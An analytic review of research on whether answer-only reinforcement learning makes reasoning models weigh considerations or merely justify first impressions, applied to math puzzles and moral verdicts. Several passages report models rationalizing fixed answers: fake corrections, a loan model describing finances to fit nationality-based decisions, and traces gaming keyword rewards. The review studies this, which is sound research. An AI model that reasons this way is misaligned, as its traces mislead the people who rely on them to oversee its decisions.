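The best-known sign of evaluation under answer-only reward is the word "Wait". DeepSeek's 2025 paper on R1 drew attention to traces in which the model stopped and re-evaluated the problem step by step, which many readers took as evidence that it had learned to correct itself. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested that interpretation by training small models with GRPO and using GPT-4o to mark traces in which the model switched strategies.

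Such shifts appeared in about 6.3 percent of more than a million traces and did not become more frequent with training. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, traces with a shift were correct 2.6 percent of the time, compared with 16.4 percent for traces without one.

That comparison exaggerates the difference, because about 83 percent of the shifts came from sliding-block puzzles that the model almost never solved. On math problems alone, accuracy was 14 percent with a shift and 33 percent without, and comparing traces on the same problem narrows the gap to about 8 points. The remaining gap doesn't show that changing course lowers accuracy, since a model may be more likely to change course when its solution is already failing.

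The model's accuracy on math rose from 32.2 to 40.6 percent when it was prompted to reconsider and try again, with about twice as many answers changing from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Reconsidering could therefore help this model, but answer-only training hadn't made it reconsider more often without a prompt.

Kim and colleagues found the opposite trend on Countdown, where traces contradicted themselves more as training went on. The results may differ because the Countdown model learned more. Its accuracy rose by more than 50 points, while d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's smallest model went from 31 to 35 percent on math. The measures also differ, since an objection such as "that can't be right" can count as a conflict even if the strategy stays the same.

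By step 120, the Countdown traces read like a conversation between two people who called themselves "we", admitted failed attempts and proposed new ones. Conflict increased, but reconciliation, in which the trace combines opposing views, hardly increased. Kim and colleagues infer that the approaches compete. Competition is enough on Countdown because arithmetic can show whether any attempt is right, but it is less useful for questions on which both sides are partly right.

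Some evidence suggests that this kind of text helps models answer correctly. Kim and colleagues took an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and amplified an internal feature associated with expressions of surprise such as "Oh!" Accuracy on Countdown rose from 27.1 to 54.8 percent, and suppressing the feature lowered it to 23.8 percent. Amplifying the feature also produced more disagreement and much more verification, but the researchers estimate that verification and similar behaviors account for less than a quarter of the gain.

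### How often reflection changes the answer

*First Try Matters* measures what eight reasoning models do after producing a candidate answer, using five sets of math problems. Half of the models were trained with reinforcement learning and half by imitation. More than 90 percent of reflections left the answer unchanged, and in most cases fewer than 2 percent corrected a wrong answer. Text after the first candidate took up 17 to 48 percent of the tokens and added only 1.4 to 3.5 points of accuracy.

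These figures make reflection look slightly less useful than it is. A check of 100 traces found 426 candidate answers, or about three reflections per trace, so a model that corrects itself once and then confirms the result twice has a correction rate of only one in three. The gain in accuracy is easier to interpret. If a model's first answer is right 70 percent of the time and reflection raises that to 73 percent, reflection has fixed, on balance, one in ten of the wrong first answers.

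The study also leaves out any checking before the first candidate answer. On harder problems, that answer came later in the trace and fewer reflections followed it, so some of the useful checking may have happened earlier. A supervised training experiment also supports this possibility. Models that imitated traces with six candidate answers scored about 4 points higher than models that imitated traces with one, and nearly all of the gain came from better first answers.

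*FoE* (2026) finds that reflection becomes rarer, shallower and less complete after the first solution. When the researchers inserted a warning about an error during a model's first solution, the model made a real correction 67.1 percent of the time. In later solutions, fake corrections and refusals became more common than real corrections. This looks like justification of an answer already given, though the comparison doesn't show that answer-only training caused it.

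Changes of course in a trace can reflect real changes in the answer the model favors, however. In DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, Boppana and colleagues found backtracking and sudden realizations almost exclusively in responses where their probes also detected a large change in the favored answer. Responses with steadily high confidence contained fewer of them. This match holds for whole responses, but the evidence was mixed on whether the words and the change occur at the same point in the trace.

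### What the favorable cases have in common

Evaluation grew on tasks that offered little reward for defending a first guess. A guess at the end of a chain is right half the time, and a guess on Countdown or the AIME is almost never right. But in the loan and fixed-preference experiments, which produced slanted reasoning, a simple rule always gave the rewarded answer.

The trace also did computation that the answer needed. This is provable for the chain puzzle, and it fits Yu and colleagues' finding that dependence on the trace rose most reliably on tasks with very large accuracy gains. Where the answer doesn't need the computation, the reward selects for it less strongly. By stopping traces early, Boppana and colleagues saved up to 80 percent of the tokens on MMLU's recall questions with similar accuracy, compared with 30 percent on GPQA-Diamond.

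Finally, the model could already do some of what training later strengthened. Ran-Milo and colleagues have to assume a slight initial preference for forward steps. Abdulsalam and colleagues found that valid shortcuts emerged well only if the earlier training text had contained sustained runs of shrinking steps. The same proportion of shrinking steps worked much less well when scattered among other steps. On the sliding-block puzzles, where the model had no such start, it solved practically none before training or after 950 training steps.

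Developers can supply some of that starting ability. Kim and colleagues first trained Llama-3.2-3B to imitate solutions to the same problems, written as either dialogues or monologues, then used reinforcement learning on Countdown. After 150 steps, the dialogue-trained model was right 40 percent of the time and the monologue-trained model about 18 percent. Training on Countdown dialogues also helped models learn faster to tell true political headlines from fabricated ones, a task that depends less on calculation. But that result is about accuracy, and a model can classify a headline correctly without considering the case for the other verdict.

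## How well does the argument apply to moral verdicts?

Suppose a developer gives a model short descriptions of people's conduct, has it write a trace and a verdict, and rewards it when the verdict matches a label such as "acceptable" or "wrong". Premise 1 looks strong here, since Cox and colleagues could predict small models' verdicts on social acceptability almost perfectly before the trace began. The remaining question is premise 4, whether a model that argues for its first impression matches the label at least as often as one that weighs the case.

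### Two possible verdicts

If both labels are equally common, a model that writes an irrelevant trace and then guesses earns the reward half the time, so perfect reasoning can raise its average reward by at most 0.5. On a competition problem with a whole-number answer from 0 to 999, a guess almost never succeeds, so reasoning can raise the average reward by nearly 1.

Suppose one trace in ten is a weighing trace that succeeds 90 percent of the time, and the other nine contain idle text followed by a guess. The expected GRPO advantage of the weighing trace is 0.72 with two possible verdicts and 2.81 with a thousand possible numerical answers, so training reinforces weighing about four times as strongly on the number problem.

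Adding a third verdict raises the cap to 0.67. *MET* (2026) trains models on moral reasoning that ends in the labeled answer, much as STaR did. It uses equal numbers of "yes", "no" and "ambiguous" cases. With the "ambiguous" label, a trace that ends with the considerations in balance can also earn the reward.

The cap of 0.5 applies only when weighing is compared with idle text followed by a guess. A trace that justifies a wrong initial favorite does far worse than guessing, so weighing can beat it by much more than 0.5 on those questions. A model with an idle trace can also output its first impression instead of guessing. If that impression matches the label on 85 percent of the training set, perfect reasoning can raise accuracy by at most 15 percentage points.

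### How often first impressions match the label

*ProMoral-Bench* (Thomas, Shiromani et al., 2026) tested four models from 2025 on two sets of moral questions. The questions in ETHICS are about whether the conduct in a short scenario is acceptable. Scruples uses longer stories from Reddit and has five possible verdicts: the author is to blame, the other person is, everybody is, nobody is, or more information is needed. One prompt asked directly for a verdict, and another asked for step-by-step reasoning.

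| Model | ETHICS, direct | ETHICS, step by step | Scruples, direct | Scruples, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 94.6% | 94.8% | 50.3% | 46.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.7% | 91.6% | 54.6% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.6% | 92.2% | 34.8% | 31.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 87.7% | 87.5% | 49.3% | 48.8% |

In the earlier made-up example, justifying and weighing broke even at 79 percent. Every direct figure is above that share on ETHICS and far below it on Scruples. But the break-even share also depends on how well weighing works, and only Claude matched clearly more Scruples labels when it reasoned first.

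These figures are only rough measures of first impressions. The models answered in free text, so a direct answer could include some reasoning, and Gemini 2.5 Pro normally reasons internally before it responds. The step-by-step prompt added an average of only 18 to 113 tokens per question on ETHICS, so the comparison provides little evidence about long traces.

Models did worse when prompted to deliberate longer. They matched between 72 and 90 percent of the ETHICS labels with two elaborate prompts, one built around thought experiments and the other around self-correction. This is the closest thing to evidence that models can match moral labels less often by weighing a question than by giving a first impression. However, Thomas and colleagues ran these prompts on as few as 50 questions per model, and they caution that better-designed deliberation might do better. A program also had to find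 the verdict in very long responses, which may have lowered the measured accuracy.

*Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) had six models, including GPT-5, write out their reasoning in steps. The models matched 67 to 84 percent of ETHICS labels and every label in Moral Stories, a set of clear-cut cases. The paper used 100 questions from each set, so the ETHICS range can't be compared closely with the table. The perfect score on Moral Stories is still informative because GRPO provides no training signal when every response to a question is right.

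First impressions can score highly and still reflect the details of a case. Thomas and colleagues also made small edits to 200 scenarios, and half of the edits reversed the correct verdict. One edit replaced the shampoo that a person put in a woman's coffee with sugar. Direct verdicts were only 3.5 to 5.5 points less accurate on the edited versions, and step-by-step reasoning reduced that loss for just one model. On cases this short, the first impression already reflects most of what a model would find by weighing the details in a trace.

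### When the label records a majority

Many moral labels come from the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole, where people describe a conflict and readers judge whether the poster was in the wrong. *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026) uses the forum's verdict on each post and reduces the five possible verdicts to two. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) also uses two categories, so a reader who blames only the poster counts the same as one who blames everybody.

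A two-way majority label doesn't show how close the vote was. If 60 percent of readers blame the poster, a model that weighs both sides and concludes the poster isn't to blame gets no reward. Thomas and colleagues note that the forum's users are disproportionately young, male and Western, so other groups might reach a different majority verdict. And if Haidt is right that quick intuitions produce most moral judgments, the labels partly record intuitions, which a model may match better with its first impression than with careful reasoning.

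Suppose first impressions match the label on 85 of 100 questions, and traces that weigh the arguments match it on 80. Suppose also that a panel that heard both sides at length would reject the label on 10 of those questions.

| Kind of trace | Matches label where panel agrees with it (90 questions) | Matches label where panel rejects it (10 questions) | Total matching label | Total matching panel |
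|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justifies the first impression | 78 | 7 | 85 | 81 |
| Weighs both sides | 78 | 2 | 80 | 86 |

Both kinds of trace do equally well on the 90 uncontested questions. Over the full set, weighing traces score 5 percentage points lower than the other kind when graded by the label and 5 points higher when graded by the panel. If the model starts with equal numbers of each kind, the success rates stay fixed and the KL penalty has a strength of 0.04, the best policy writes weighing traces 22 percent of the time when the label sets the reward and 78 percent of the time when the panel's verdicts do.

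The fault here arguably lies in the labels, since the same answer-only reward would select for weighing if the verdicts were better. But developers usually have the votes and no panel, and they can't tell from the votes which majorities a longer discussion would overturn. The example also assumes that the minority verdicts are better. In practice, a trace that weighs the considerations and departs from the majority may be wrong.

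### Moral questions that reward weighing

A developer can choose questions on which first impressions fail. The Scruples results suggest there are plenty, and a simple way to find them is to collect the model's direct answers and keep the questions it gets wrong.

This filter also raises the share of bad labels. In the example above, first impressions disagree with the label on 15 questions, and the panel rejects the label on 3 of those, so the share of disputed labels doubles from 10 to 20 percent. To favor weighing, the developer needs questions that are hard for the model but have reliable labels. Keeping only posts with lopsided votes would help, but it would also remove many of the dilemmas on which weighing seems most valuable.

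Some moral questions depend on facts or rules, and a model can work out the answers in its trace much as it works out an arrival time. *Are You the A-hole?* (2026) derives verdicts from four findings. If the poster did no unjustified harm, the poster is not at fault. If the poster intended the harm, the poster is at fault. If the harm was unintended, the verdict is that nobody is at fault if the poster showed empathy or apologized, and that everybody is at fault otherwise.

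Suppose someone breaks a neighbor's window by accident and apologizes. Under the rule, nobody is at fault. Removing the apology and any sign of empathy changes the verdict, but a trace that argues from the first impression may miss the change. If the labels follow this rule, answer-only reward would favor traces that check each finding.

But a model that already favors a verdict can also describe the conduct to fit it, because whether harm was intended or justified is often a matter of judgment. The model trained to decide loans by nationality described applicants' finances to fit its decisions in the same way. Rules therefore favor weighing most reliably when the question states the relevant facts.

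### Training on moral answers

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on a mixture of safety, moral and math questions. Some of the moral questions had formats that a program could grade. For the open-ended ones, a language model received the dilemma, a set of ethical criteria and the answer, and the reward depended on how likely it was to output "yes" (the answer met the criteria) rather than "no". The reward was 2.5 if "yes" was at least 2.7 times as likely as "no", −1 if "no" was at least 1.6 times as likely as "yes", and −0.5 otherwise.

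The reward was answer-only in the sense that the judge didn't read the trace, and a separate format reward required only that the trace not be empty. But the open-ended answers had to include a justification, so the judge could still reward a persuasive one.

After ordinary GRPO, the model gave approved answers to 75 percent of the moral prompts, but it gave approved answers to every version of the same dilemma only 34 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues then added a term that pulls the average reward on open-ended versions toward the average on the checkable ones, and the figures rose to 86 and 60 percent. The verdicts therefore depended less on wording, which is a good sign, but a model can also be consistent by defending the same verdict every time.

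The paper includes one abridged moral trace, about a scientist who can improve the odds of winning a grant by stressing optimistic projections that nobody has verified. The trace recommends honesty on the grounds that exaggeration undermines scientific integrity. Most people would accept the verdict, but one abridged example can't show whether training made the model deliberate more or less about such cases.

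In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to choose the action that a particular ethical theory recommends. They used two-option dilemmas on which utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics don't all agree, so a fixed first impression can't satisfy every theory. The labels came from Claude Sonnet 4, which had reasoned from each theory in turn. On 50 new dilemmas, a score for alignment with utilitarianism, relative to the other theories, rose from 0.21 to 0.96. The score for deontology rose from 0.21 to 0.66 and then fell with further training. Training for virtue ethics, which the model already favored, produced no improvement.

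The utilitarian model may have learned to compare consequences, or it may have learned a shortcut, such as picking the option that breaks a rule, since utilitarianism often differs from the other two theories on such options. The traces might have shown which it learned, but An and Du didn't analyze them. Their reward also depended on the reasoning, not just the answer. It added 0.3 for each of the chosen theory's keywords in the reasoning, up to a total of 2, so a trace could get the full bonus by using that theory's vocabulary without considering any objection.

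Other rewards for moral reasoning have a similar weakness. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) describes training models on a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where a judge reads their reasoning and gives a reward. Among other criteria, the judge checks whether the reasoning supports the action, and a trace that justifies the action easily meets that criterion.

### When the reward is for arguing well

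The closest thing to a measurement of weighing during moral training comes from a model rewarded for good arguments. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) took 156 dilemmas from classic novels and used a logic program to confirm that nobody could fulfill both duties in each. A small Gemma model wrote eight arguments per prompt from an assigned ethical theory, compared them in pairs and received higher rewards for the ones it preferred. The reward applied only to words in the visible answer, but the reasoning traces still shrank from 392 to 265 words, perhaps because the same parameters produce both.

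De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues compared the model's answers from its first and second passes through the dilemmas. Words that give reasons or make concessions, such as "because", "though" and "even if", were less common in the second pass. "Must" and "should" were more common by about one standard deviation, though most of that increase came from longer answers. The researchers conclude that the model had moved from weighing duties against each other toward issuing binding verdicts.

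The model also became more decisive on new questions. On ambiguous dilemmas, reversing the order of the options changed its verdict 6.6 percent of the time, compared with 14.3 percent before training. But when a conflict was presented from each person's side in turn, its verdict still favored whoever was telling the story in about 44 percent of cases, almost as often as before. Its accuracy at matching fables to their morals fell from 56.5 to 53.4 percent.

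This result suggests that replacing the label with a grade for argument quality won't necessarily keep the model weighing competing considerations. In a version of the experiment that also rewarded the trace, the model wrote longer traces but still showed much of the same shift in style. The result doesn't test the argument about answer-only reward, however, because the score didn't depend on a label. The prompts also told the model to argue from one theory, which encourages one-sided answers, and the word counts cover only the visible answers.

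The starting model may already have favored justification over evaluation. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) argues that ordinary training on human or AI approval rewards answers that appeal to rights and universal principles, whether or not those principles guide the model's decisions. If so, the reference policy already writes principled-sounding justifications for moral questions, and KL regularization would help to preserve them. Training on moral questions may also leave less variety in responses for KL regularization to preserve. *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?* (2026) finds that high-scoring responses to moral questions resemble one another more than high-scoring responses to math problems do.

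No published study seems to have trained a model on moral labels with answer-only reward and measured how much it weighs considerations in its traces before and after. *MoReBench* (2025) could be used for such a study. It scores the process of moral reasoning as well as the verdict, including whether a model identifies the relevant considerations and weighs the trade-offs. An experimenter could apply it to the same model before and after training, once with majority labels and once with labels that follow a stated rule. If the majority labels are what penalize weighing, the model's scores should fall after training on them and hold steady or rise after training on the rule-based labels.
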